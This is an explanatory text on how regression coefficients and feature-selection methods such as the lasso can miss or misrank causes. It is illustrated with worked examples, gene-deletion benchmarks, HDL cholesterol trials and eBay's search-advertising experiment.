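The regression fits a single aide effect for both schools, and the best-fitting value is about 0.29. This is far too low for School 1, where pupils with an aide score 1 point above the rest. To fit their high scores, the regression sets School 1's baseline about 0.53 above the true score of a pupil in a regular class. Few pupils there are in regular classes, so overestimating their scores adds little to the total error. But the many pupils in small classes scored no better than the true baseline, and the regression can only fit their scores by giving small classes a negative coefficient.

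The contamination would disappear if aides were equally effective in both schools, or if each school assigned aides and small classes independently, so that some pupils got both. One remedy is to estimate each treatment's effect separately, using only the pupils who received that treatment and those who received none. But the separate estimates average over different mixes of schools, which makes the treatments harder to rank.

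Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for the problem in nine published applications. They found no evidence of it in the six randomised experiments, but found meaningful bias in two of the three observational studies of racial disparities. In the real Project STAR, the effects varied between schools, but the shares of pupils in each kind of class varied too little for this to matter. In observational data, people's circumstances usually have much more influence on which treatment they get.

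## How feature selection drops causes

Someone with 200 features and a limited budget will often let an algorithm shorten the list, then look for something to change among the features that remain. If the algorithm drops a cause, readers are less likely to notice the problem than they would be with a misleading coefficient, because the dropped feature doesn't appear in the output.

Most selection algorithms belong to one of three families. Screening scores each feature on its own, usually by its correlation with the outcome, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Correlation misses nonlinear relationships. Raskutti and colleagues point out that mutual information avoids this, because it is zero only when two variables are independent. Neither score can detect features that matter only in combination, like the two coin flips described earlier.

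Stepwise search fits the model to different subsets of the features and compares the results. A forward search starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the error. A backward search starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least. Both stop when the error on held-out data, or a score that charges a fee for each feature, no longer improves. They are shortcuts, because 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. (Machine-learning researchers call a search of this kind a wrapper.)

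The lasso fits the coefficients and selects the features in one step, by minimising

½ × mean squared error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

Ridge regression adds almost no penalty for a very small coefficient, so it generally doesn't set coefficients to exactly zero. The lasso penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is. If moving a coefficient away from zero would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, the coefficient stays at zero and the feature drops out.

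All three families look for features that help to predict the outcome, and a cause can fail to help for several reasons.

### Causes behind a mediator

With unlimited data, an ideal selector would keep only the outcome's Markov blanket, because no other feature would improve the prediction. In a causal graph without hidden variables, the blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

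Suppose a city wants to reduce a gut infection. Leaks in old pipes (L) contaminate the drinking water (W), contaminated water makes the infection (Y) more severe, and the infection causes fever (F). An unrelated vaccine (V) also causes fever. Let L and V be independent, and let

W = L + noise
Y = W + noise (variance 1)
F = Y + V + noise (variance 0.25)

The Markov blanket of the infection is W, F and V. It includes the vaccine because a fever is weaker evidence of infection in someone who has just had the vaccine. F − V is the infection plus a little noise, like the tumour marker in an earlier example, so the best predictor is 0.2W + 0.8F − 0.8V.

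| Feature | Weight in the best predictor | Effect on the infection of raising it by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 0, so dropped | 1 |
| Contaminated water | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fever | 0.8 | 0 |
| Vaccine | −0.8 | 0 |

Two of the three selected features have no effect on the infection, and the selector has dropped the leaks, the one thing that the city can repair. Practice dropped out of the earlier example with skill and exam marks for the same reason.

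Whether a selector keeps a cause also depends on what else the dataset records. If nobody had tested the water, the leaks would be a direct cause relative to the remaining features and would get a weight of 0.11. An ideal selector therefore drops more of the early causes when the dataset records more of the steps leading up to the outcome.

Statistical guarantees do not help here, because they concern relevance for prediction. The knockoff method, for example, creates a synthetic copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. It keeps a feature only if the feature predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy does. This limits the expected share of false discoveries to a chosen level, such as 10%. But as Raskutti and colleagues explain, a false discovery means a feature that is irrelevant once all the others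 are known. By that definition, fever would count as a true discovery and the leaks as a false one.

Some importance scores keep distant causes. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y and Shapley values that measure predictive value by averaging a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. X₁ gets a positive score because it helps to predict Y when the subset contains neither X₂ nor X₃. The same averaging would also give fever a positive score, so a positive score does not show that a feature is a cause.

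Keeping the distant cause in the model is not enough to predict the effect of changing it. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome has two direct causes, Z and B, and Z depends on X and A. If an analyst changes only A in a single model trained on all the features, Z keeps its old value, although changing A in reality would also change Z. Zapata Gonzalez instead fits one model for each variable, using only its direct causes. The first model predicts the new Z from X and the new A, and the second predicts the outcome from that Z and B. This method requires a causal graph, which a selection algorithm does not supply.

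### Causes replaced by a stand-in

Feature selection can also drop a cause in favor of a feature that merely correlates with it. In the lasso with penalty λ, if the features all have variance 1, every selected feature has an absolute covariance of exactly λ with the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained. Every dropped feature has an absolute covariance of λ or less. As the penalty is lowered from a very large value, the first feature to enter the model is the one most strongly correlated with the outcome. Any other feature enters only when its absolute covariance with the unexplained part reaches λ, and a feature that resembles one already in the model may not enter until the penalty is much smaller.

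Suppose rainfall R and fertilizer N each add 1 to a crop's yield. Leaves are greener where both are plentiful, but their colour has no effect on the yield:

Y = R + N + noise
G = 0.6R + 0.6N + noise

All three features have variance 1, and R and N are independent. Greenness has a covariance of 1.2 with the yield, compared with 1 for each cause, so it enters the lasso first as the penalty falls. At any penalty between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso keeps greenness and drops both causes. Below 0.7 the causes enter too, but greenness stays in the model at every positive penalty, however large the sample.

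The lasso can find the right features only if the irrelevant ones do not resemble the relevant ones too closely. The test is to regress each irrelevant feature on all the relevant ones and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the total is below 1 for every irrelevant feature, the lasso can drop them all, given enough data and a suitable penalty. Greenness fails the test because its total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. With coefficients of 0.4 the total would be 0.8, and the lasso would drop greenness. The guarantee also requires a correct linear model and a small number of relevant features whose coefficients are not too small. An analyst can run this test on real data only if they already know which features are relevant.

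Even when the condition holds, chance can determine which of two similar features is selected first in a finite sample. Suppose Y = 0.3C + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and a second feature has no effect on Y but has a correlation of 0.95 with the cause C. In a sample of 100 cases, the second feature has the higher correlation with Y about a third of the time, and the lasso and forward search then both select it first. With 1,000 cases, this happens about 7% of the time.

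Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, showed how much this matters in real data. They predicted the logarithm of home value for 51,808 owner-occupied homes in the 2011 American Housing Survey, using 150 variables plus indicators for missing answers. They randomly divided the homes into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted the lasso separately to each group with the same penalty, so the results could differ only because the groups contained different homes.

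Each of the ten models dropped more than half of the variables, but few variables were consistently kept or dropped. The models nonetheless predicted about equally well. Many housing variables, such as floor area and the number of rooms, can replace each other in a prediction, so accuracy hardly depends on which of them the lasso keeps. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model has kept the right ones. Anyone who fitted a single model and concluded that the dropped variables do not affect house prices would have reached a different conclusion with another group of homes.

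Feature selection can also keep a symptom and drop a direct cause, even though the direct cause belongs to the Markov blanket. In the tumour example with the more precise marker, the marker alone predicts the tumour's size with a mean squared error of 0.0488, and adding the cause lowers this to 0.0476. A stepwise search that penalizes each added feature needs a fairly large sample before this 2% improvement outweighs the penalty. With both features standardized, the lasso drops the cause at any penalty above about 0.08.

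### Causes hidden by regulation

A good thermostat makes it hard to see that heating and cooling affect the temperature of a room. Shalizi works through this case in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021). Let X be the temperature outside, C the amount of cooling (negative on days when the system heats) and Y the temperature inside. A warmer day raises the indoor temperature, and cooling lowers it:

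Y = X − C + u₂

Each morning the owner measures the outdoor temperature and sets the system to keep the house at a target of y₀, with some error u₁:

C = X − y₀ + u₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Y = y₀ − u₁ + u₂. The weather term cancels, so the weather's correlation with the indoor temperature is zero. Cooling is still correlated with the indoor temperature, but only through the owner's errors.

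Suppose the standard deviation is 10 degrees for the outdoor temperature, 0.5 degrees for the owner's errors and 1 degree for the other fluctuations. The correlation between cooling and the indoor temperature is then −0.02. An analyst would need about 21 years of daily readings to have an even chance of finding that correlation statistically significant. Screening would almost certainly drop both features.

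Regressing the indoor temperature on both features gives the correct coefficients, 1 for the weather and −1 for cooling. Among days with the same weather, cooling differs only because of the owner's errors, and each extra unit lowers the temperature by one degree. After 100 days, the coefficient on cooling has a standard error of only 0.2.

As Shalizi points out, this works only if control is imperfect. If the owner made no errors, cooling would be an exact linear function of the weather, and least squares could not separate the two. Even with imperfect control, smaller errors make the effect harder to estimate. Cutting the errors to a tenth of their size would multiply the standard error by ten, so the same precision would take 100 times as many days.

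The full regression helps only if the selection method considers both features together. Alone, the weather explains none of the variation in indoor temperature and cooling explains 0.05%, but together they explain 20%. A forward search would probably stop before adding either feature. A backward search would keep both, because removing either one loses almost all of the 20%. With standardized features, the lasso drops both at any penalty above 0.025, because the correct model needs two very large coefficients with opposite signs, and the penalty grows with the size of the coefficients.

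Screening out cooling is a more serious mistake than screening out the weather. While the thermostat is running, a warmer day does not change the indoor temperature, so the weather's total effect is zero. Its direct effect of 1 would matter only if the system broke down. Cooling has a total effect of −1, and its correlation with indoor temperature is close to zero only because the weather confounds it.

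The weather's two paths to the indoor temperature cancel each other, as in a well-known example that the philosopher Germund Hesslow gave in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. If the two paths balance, pill users and other women have the same rate of thrombosis. The pill's average total effect is then zero, so dropping it from the model is correct for that effect. But for a woman who would not become pregnant anyway, the pill only raises the risk of thrombosis.

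Researchers usually defend the faithfulness assumption by arguing that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. The assumption is less safe for systems that regulate themselves. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, uses the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, to argue that such systems violate faithfulness in a different way from cancelling paths. He argues that the usual defences do not apply to them and that we should expect such cases to be widespread. Other examples of regulation include living bodies, which control temperature and blood sugar, and central banks, which adjust interest rates to keep inflation steady. Doctors who give higher doses to sicker patients can likewise make an effective drug look unrelated to recovery.

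### A dropped confounder

Dropping one feature can also distort the coefficients of the others. Suppose someone screens out the weather but keeps cooling because they can control it. With cooling as the only feature, its coefficient is −0.0025 instead of −1.

The lasso can do similar damage to an analyst who wants the effect of one particular feature, D. Let

Y = 0.1D + 0.2Z + noise

where D, Z and the noise all have variance 1, and Z is a confounder that has a correlation of 0.9 with D. The analyst exempts D from the penalty to make sure that it stays in the model. The lasso then keeps Z only if Z can explain enough of what D leaves unexplained. The part of Z that D does not predict has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and its covariance with Y is 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038. At any penalty above 0.038 the lasso drops Z. By the omitted-variable formula, the coefficient on D becomes 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9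 = 0.28, nearly three times the true effect.

For prediction, this is a reasonable choice. Dropping Z raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.0076, less than 1%. Exempting D, however, allowed it to take over most of Z's predictive work without paying for it. (If the analyst penalised D too, the lasso would keep both features at any penalty below 0.19 and drop D above that.)

Penalties above 0.038 are common. With 5,000 cases and 100 candidate controls, a standard formula gives a penalty of about 0.054. In such a sample, Z would be highly significant in ordinary least squares, with a t-statistic of about 6, but the lasso would almost always drop it. An analyst who then refitted the model without Z would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.31 for an effect that is actually 0.1.

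### Double selection

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, proposed a remedy called double selection. It looks for controls that predict D as well as for controls that predict Y, and it has three steps:

1. Use the lasso to predict D from the candidate controls, and note which ones it selects. In the example, Z has a covariance of 0.9 with D, so the lasso keeps Z at any penalty below 0.9.
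2. Use the lasso to predict Y from the candidate controls, leaving D out. Z has a covariance of 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.29 with Y, so the lasso keeps Z at any penalty below 0.29.
3. Regress Y on D and every control selected in either step, by ordinary least squares with no penalty. With Z in the model, the coefficient on D is 0.1.

Either of the first two steps alone would have kept Z here. The analyst may also add controls that neither step selected but that seem important for other reasons.

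The omitted-variable formula explains why selecting controls on both the outcome Y and D works much better than selecting on Y alone. Selecting on Y alone guarantees only that a dropped control adds little to the prediction once D is in the model. If the control's link to D (δ in the formula) is strong, the bias can still be large compared with the standard error. A control that neither step selects must have weak links to both D and Y, so the bias is the product of two small numbers. Each can be about as large as the penalty, which shrinks roughly like 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. The bias then shrinks roughly like 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks like 1/√n.

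Belloni and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations. After selection on the outcome equation alone, the distribution of estimates had two peaks, and standard confidence intervals were unreliable. With double selection, the distribution was close to the normal curve that those intervals assume. In the example, selection on the outcome equation alone would produce a similar two-peaked distribution if the penalty were close to 0.038. About half of the samples would drop Z and give estimates around 0.28, and the rest would keep it and give estimates near 0.1.

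The method assumes that the candidate controls together are enough to remove the confounding of D, and that a small number of them would do nearly as well as the full list (sparsity). Because it chooses controls by how well they predict, it can select a variable that should never have been on the list, such as skill in the example of practice and exam marks.

### Controls that both steps miss

Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, showed that double selection can leave a substantial bias when the lasso misses relevant controls, because both steps can miss the same ones. Many applied researchers had thought the method was safe even in that case.

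Suppose D has no effect on Y, but 20 independent confounders, each with variance 1, affect both D and Y with a coefficient of 0.03. There are 10,000 cases, 4,000 candidate controls, and noise of variance 1 in both equations. The recommended penalty is then about 0.048, so each step will miss most of the confounders. If both steps miss all of them, the bias is about 20 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.018. The standard error is 0.01, so an analyst would often report a significant effect where there is none.

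Wüthrich and Zhu found large biases even with only five relevant controls, in simulations with the same numbers of cases and candidates. They also drew samples from two large real datasets, on retirement saving and racial gaps in test scores, and compared the estimates with those from the full data. The biases were substantial even with far more cases than controls. Whether the lasso misses a control depends on the control's coefficient multiplied by its standard deviation, so changing the units does not help. Controls that hardly vary, such as an indicator for a rare category, are especially likely to be missed, much as causes that hardly vary predict little.

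Reducing the penalty was not a general solution in their simulations and could itself cause substantial bias. They suggest checking whether the estimate stays stable when the penalty increases, and adding controls that theory or earlier research recommends. If there are fewer controls than cases, an analyst can also use ordinary least squares with all the controls and standard errors designed for many controls. This was unbiased in their simulations, though the confidence intervals were somewhat wider. They present their results as a warning, but still consider double selection a clear improvement on selecting once.

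Other researchers have tried to repair the method. *Estimation in high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) keeps the two selection steps but replaces the lasso with Autometrics, another selection algorithm. Chetverikov, Sørensen and Tsyvinski (2026), in *Triple/Double-Debiased Lasso*, add a correction that removes the next-largest part of the bias caused by the penalty. In their simulations, the confidence intervals contained the true value more reliably.

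Neither change makes the sparsity assumption true. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2025), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, point out that sparsity depends on how the analyst codes the controls. Suppose nine of ten regions are alike and the tenth differs. Only one region needs a non-zero coefficient if the reference category is one of the nine alike, but nine regions need one if it is the tenth. Ordinary least squares gives the same estimate for D either way, but the lasso may select different controls.

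They tested this on three published applications, including one from Belloni and colleagues on whether legal abortion reduced crime in the United States. That dataset has 576 observations and, without the redundant ones, 294 controls. For violent crime, the estimate ranged from −0.216 to −0.109, depending only on which redundant controls they removed. In a study of whether deaths among white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the South, the estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, a difference of more than three standard errors. Ordinary least squares gave 0.12 however they coded the controls.

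Kolesár and colleagues also developed two tests of the sparsity assumption, and these tended to reject sparsity in all three applications. They recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of controls is close to the number of cases or exceeds it. If the errors have constant variance and sparsity holds, selection can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the ratio of controls to cases. With 100 controls and 1,000 cases, the reduction is at most 10%.

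In the abortion data, the ratio is about one half, so selection should reduce the standard error by at most about 30%. The reported standard error for violent crime fell by 85%, from 0.755 to 0.112. The formula applies only roughly to these data, but the gap suggests that much of the apparent precision came from leaving out controls that predict abortion rates. Least squares avoids this problem, but its estimate here is too imprecise to be very informative about the effect.

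### What a selected set contains

Selection does produce compact models that predict well. Mullainathan and Spiess trained several methods on 10,000 homes and tested them on the other 41,808. The lasso reached an R² of 43.3%, compared with 41.7% for least squares with every variable. For a tax office valuing homes, it makes little difference whether the model uses floor area or the number of rooms. Fewer features also cost less to collect.

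A selected set also contains every direct cause among the measured features if faithfulness holds, the sample is large enough to reveal every dependence, and the method correctly tests whether each feature adds information once the others are known. This holds even if hidden variables confound some of those causes.

Such a set can be a starting point for finding something to change. Someone who knows how the features arise can remove the symptoms and the other causes of those symptoms, then ask what causes each remaining feature. In the infection example, this leaves the contaminated water, and asking how it became contaminated leads to the pipes.

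## Tests of predictive rankings against real interventions

Most of the examples so far came from equations with known effects. With real data, researchers can check a ranking by changing the features and seeing what happens to the outcome. Geneticists can do this on a large scale by switching off genes one at a time and measuring the activity of all the others.

### Gene deletions in yeast

In *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*, Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues (2010) used measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary yeast cultures and in 234 strains that each lacked one gene. They applied each method only to the ordinary cultures, to predict how much each deletion would change the activity of every other gene. They ranked the roughly 1.25 million predicted effects by size and compared the top of the list with the measured effects. A prediction counted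 as correct if the measured effect was among the largest 10%.

| Method | Correct among the top 50 predictions |
|---|---|
| IDA, based on a causal graph | 33 |
| Lasso | 10 |
| Elastic net (lasso and ridge penalties combined) | 8 |
| Random guessing | 5, give or take 2.1 |

The lasso did about twice as well as guessing, but 40 of its top 50 predictions were wrong. The elastic net did about as well as guessing. One likely reason is that a deletion's total effect passes through many other genes, while a regression on all the genes gives an indirect cause a coefficient of zero. The lasso also can't keep more genes than there are samples, so with 63 cultures it must drop nearly all the genes.

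IDA stands for "intervention-calculus when the DAG is absent", where a DAG is a causal graph without loops. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) introduced it with a practical problem in mind. Biologists wanted to know which genes of a bacterium affect how much riboflavin it produces, so that they could test the most promising ones first. The method has three steps:

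1. Estimate the causal graph as far as the data allow. The usual method, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of genes. It removes a link if the two genes are uncorrelated, or if adjusting for one neighbouring gene makes them uncorrelated, then two neighbouring genes, and so on. Rules about colliders then give some of the remaining links a direction.
2. For each gene X, list every set of direct causes that fits the estimated graph. A link without a direction could run either way, so there may be several sets.
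3. For each set, regress the outcome on X and the genes in the set. If the set is right, the coefficient on X is its total effect, because the direct causes of X block every back-door path and none of them is downstream of X. If the set contains the outcome itself, the effect is zero.

The result is a list of possible effects, and the smallest of them in absolute value gives a cautious score.

Suppose A affects B, and B affects Y. A and Y are correlated, but not after adjusting for B, so the algorithm removes the link between A and Y. Three graphs still fit the data: A → B → Y, A ← B → Y and A ← B ← Y. B has the same effect on Y in the first two graphs but none in the third, so the cautious score is zero. Now suppose that B has a second cause, C, which is unrelated to A. A and C are uncorrelated but become correlated after adjusting for B, so B must be a collider, with arrows from both A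 and C. If Y also had an arrow into B, adjusting for B would make A and Y correlated, but it removes their correlation. The arrow must therefore run from B to Y, which leaves only one possible effect.

This reasoning assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops and that no influences cancel exactly. The regressions in step 3 also assume linear effects. Maathuis and Nandy acknowledge in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) that real data typically violate some of these assumptions, so they consider tests like the yeast experiment very important.

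The 63 yeast cultures provide little information about the graph. The PC algorithm's output depends on the order of the genes in the data file, which should not matter. Across 26 orderings, each estimated graph had roughly 5,000 links, but only about 2,000 links appeared in almost all the graphs. A later version of the algorithm removes this dependence from the step that decides which genes to link. Maathuis and Nandy recommend combining it with repeated fitting on random subsamples. They add that the standard errors from the final regressions are too small because they are calculated as if the estimated graph were correct.

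Maathuis and colleagues ran a second test on simulated gene networks from a public competition. They checked each method's top ten predictions for each of five ten-gene networks. IDA got 16 of the 50 right, the elastic net got 6, and the lasso got 5, the same as guessing would achieve. This was the best of four settings for IDA, which did at least as well as the two regression methods in the other three.

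The yeast result is good evidence that a ranking by regression weight can miss strong effects that a causal method finds in the same data, but weaker evidence about how well IDA works in general. A prediction counted as correct if the effect was in the top tenth, so the count ignores how accurate the predicted sizes were. The margin of 2.1 for guessing also assumes that the 50 predictions are independent. If many of them concerned the same few deletions, and those deletions affected many genes, a few lucky choices could produce many correct predictions. Maathuis and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept and recommend following up the predictions with experiments.

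### A biased choice of deletions

A larger yeast dataset, published in 2014, covered 6,170 genes in 262 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples with a gene deleted. Several studies using it found that newer causal methods beat the lasso. Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, argue that much of this advantage came from how the experimenters chose which genes to delete.

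Long and Ha re-examined two methods. Invariant causal prediction selects features whose relationship with the outcome stays the same whether or not someone has intervened elsewhere. The causal Dantzig applies the least-squares formula to the difference between the covariances in the ordinary and the gene-deletion samples, so that the influence of hidden common causes cancels if it is the same in both. Unlike IDA in the earlier test, both methods use data from deletions as well as from ordinary samples. Long and Ha held back a third of the deletions at a time for testing. They counted a prediction as correct if the deletion pushed the other gene's activity outside the range seen in the ordinary samples. About 6% of pairs met this criterion.

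Under the usual scoring, the top five predictions from invariant causal prediction were all correct, as were eight of its top ten. But the method often ranked both directions of a pair highly. The reverse of its first prediction ranked third among tens of millions of pairs, and two of the top ten predictions ranked below their own reverse. For nine of the ten pairs, nobody could check the reverse because the experimenters had deleted only one of the two genes. They had chosen genes they already believed regulated others, so the direction that could be checked was also more likely to be true. A method that detected only strong correlations could therefore appear to detect causes.

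Long and Ha removed this advantage by scoring only pairs in which the experimenters had deleted both genes, which left about 2.2 million pairs. Every method did much worse. Invariant causal prediction came last, and the causal Dantzig beat the lasso by just three correct predictions.

The top ten predictions may have another weakness. Yeast gene names record a gene's position on its chromosome, and in seven of the eight correct pairs, such as YLL019C and YLL020C, the two genes are close neighbours. Deleting a gene can disturb its neighbour by altering the DNA between them. The deletion then has a real effect, but reducing the deleted gene's activity in some other way might have none.

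Although the lasso kept pace, it can rank a consequence above a cause. Long and Ha also simulated data with about 6,400 variables, no hidden confounders and no feedback, and ran each setting 100 times. In the simplest version, the outcome had one direct cause and one direct consequence. The lasso ranked the cause first in every run when the cause was the variable most strongly correlated with the outcome, but in none when the consequence was. The second case is the tumour-marker problem in a simulation of realistic size. In that case, the causal Dantzig ranked the cause first in 35% to 46% of runs, compared with 19% to 34% for randomly shuffling the four features that the lasso had selected. With two causes and two consequences, the causal Dantzig did worse than shuffling.

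Long and Ha did not test IDA, so their results do not overturn its 33 correct predictions out of 50. However, the 2010 test also covered only predictions about genes that someone had chosen to delete. Restricting that test to gene pairs in which both genes had been deleted would be a useful check.

### Gene activity in human cells

More recent experiments use human cells. A technique called CRISPR interference reduces the activity of one chosen gene in each cell, and sequencing then measures the activity of the other genes. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 methods on two such datasets with about 325,000 cells in total. Each method produced a list of links from one gene to another. The benchmark then measured how much reducing the first gene's activity changed the second's in cells held back for testing.

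Methods that used data from the interventions did no better than methods that used only undisturbed cells, and methods derived from causal theory did no better than others. GRNBoost and Sortnregress were among the top performers in both datasets. GRNBoost predicts each gene from all the others with decision trees and reports the most useful predictors. It found many real effects but also reported many false ones. Sortnregress orders the genes by how much they vary and regresses each gene on those before it.

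Most of the causal methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran these methods on each group separately. Any gene outside a group could then be a hidden confounder. Real gene networks also contain feedback loops, which most of the methods assume do not exist. The benchmark therefore shows how these methods perform when their assumptions fail, as they do in practice for biologists.

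In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) used simulations to test where the methods fail. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on the share of its links that were real and the share of real links it found, giving more weight to the first. In simulated networks of ten genes with no measurement noise, the two best causal methods scored 0.92 and 0.90. A later version of GRNBoost scored 0.53 because it often got the direction of a link wrong. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, the causal methods lost their advantage.

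The next test used real melanoma cells in which experimenters had disrupted 221 genes, one per cell. At this scale, the two most similar inferred networks shared only 4.8% of their links, so most of the methods must have been largely wrong. The highest-scoring method simply compares a gene's average activity in cells with and without a given intervention. This is unsurprising because the scores reward links with large measured effects. The method only summarizes experimental results, so it cannot predict the effect of disrupting a gene that nobody has disrupted yet.

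Biologists have also tried to read causal links from large neural networks trained on gene activity. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two of these networks, scGPT and Geneformer. Their attention weights control how much the network draws on one gene when it processes another, so a large weight might indicate that the first gene regulates the second. As predictors of real interventions, these weights scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple scores that describe each gene on its own reached 0.81 to 0.88, and adding the attention weights did not improve them. A method can therefore appear to detect which gene affects which when it has only identified genes that respond to many interventions or cause many changes.

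*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) used a more elaborate technique to trace links inside such models and checked 282,250 gene pairs against real interventions. The links gave the right direction of change 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their strength was almost uncorrelated with the size of the real effect (correlation 0.038). For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets responded significantly more often than other genes did, compared with about 30 expected by chance at a 5% significance threshold.

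Predicting the result of an intervention directly has also proved difficult. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on interventions on one or two genes, and none beat the simple baselines. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that the large models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and describes the question as open. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* reports that its causal model accurately predicted the effects of combinations of interventions that were absent from its training data. That model was trained on experimental data, so its task differs from ranking genes by their weights in undisturbed cells.

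### Raising HDL and lowering LDL

In medicine, researchers usually test one feature at a time, and HDL cholesterol was among the most promising. An increase of one standard deviation in HDL is associated with an odds ratio of 0.62 for heart attack, but the corresponding genetic estimate is 0.93, which is consistent with no effect.

The genetic studies use Mendelian randomisation, which treats inheritance as a natural experiment. Parents pass on gene variants largely at random, so carriers of a variant that raises HDL should not differ systematically from non-carriers in diet, exercise or other habits. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* examined one such variant, carried by about 2.6% of people, in 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not. If the observational relationship were causal, the carriers' extra HDL should have lowered their odds of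 a heart attack by 13%. The observed odds ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11, which only just excludes the expected 0.87.

The same study combined 14 variants that affect only HDL into a score to produce the estimate of 0.93. It also built a score from 13 variants that affect only LDL, to check that the method could detect a lipid that does affect heart attack risk. The LDL score was clearly associated with heart attacks, so the weak HDL result was not simply a failure of the method.

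Some genetic evidence suggests that HDL may protect against coronary artery disease after all. Many variants affect several blood fats at once, so *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions* (Burgess, Freitag and colleagues, 2014) estimated the effects of HDL, LDL and triglycerides together from 185 variants. The wide interval around 0.93 is also consistent with a modest benefit, but not with an effect as large as the observational relationship.

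The drug trials are hard to reconcile with a large benefit from raising HDL. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib had no detectable benefit. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the earlier CETP inhibitor torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, but patients who took it had more deaths and cardiovascular events, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of HDL alone.

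Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL by a different route, did not help either. *HDL Function Versus Small Dense LDL* describes two trials of niacin in patients who were already taking statins. In AIM-HIGH, HDL rose from about 35 to 42 mg/dL, but patients taking niacin had no fewer cardiovascular events than those on statins alone. In HPS2-THRIVE, which enrolled more than 25,000 people, HDL rose by about 6 mg/dL and LDL fell by about 10, but vascular events did not fall significantly. No single trial is conclusive, but the drugs worked in different ways and had different side effects, so side effects are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit in all of them.

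By contrast, LDL-lowering drugs reduced major vascular events. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010) pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants and found that these events fell by about a fifth for each reduction of 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) in LDL. Yet in the PREVENT example at the start, changing total cholesterol, which includes LDL, had far less influence on predicted risk than changing HDL. Someone who chose a drug target by its influence on predicted risk would have wrongly chosen HDL over LDL.

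Drug developers originally designed CETP inhibitors to raise HDL, but *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* explains that researchers now value them for lowering LDL. A newer one, obicetrapib, lowers LDL by 40% to 50% and raises HDL by up to 165%.

### Search advertising at eBay

In 2012, eBay tested the effect of its search advertising by turning it off. Companies often estimate the return on advertising by relating sales to spending, but people who search for a product are already more likely to buy it. Because eBay paid for each click, its spending also rose whenever more people wanted to shop. Demand was therefore a common cause of advertising spending and sales.

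The first test in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) concerned advertisements shown to people who had searched for the word "eBay". When eBay stopped buying these advertisements on some search engines, 99.5% of the lost clicks arrived through unpaid search results instead. These users were already looking for eBay, and the advertisement was only a convenient link.

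eBay tested whether advertisements increase sales when people search for a product, such as a guitar, without naming a shop. For about 60 days, it turned off these advertisements in a random selection of regions in the United States. Advertising increased sales by an estimated 0.7% or so, only a small difference that could have been due to chance.

| How they estimated the return on advertising | Estimated return |
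|---|---|
| Regression of sales on spending | 4,173% |
| The same regression, adjusted for region and date | 1,632% |
| Randomised experiment | −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%) |

A return of −63% means that each dollar spent brought back 37 cents. Adjusting the regression for region and date lowered the estimated return from 4,173% to 1,632%. This removed more than half of the error, but the estimate was still an enormous profit when the actual result was a large loss. An analyst who saw the estimate fall that far might reasonably have thought that the adjustment had fixed the problem.

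New and infrequent eBay customers bought more because of the advertisements, but most of the money went on advertisements clicked by frequent customers, who would have bought anyway. eBay was also unusually well known, and a little-known shop may gain much more from appearing in search results.

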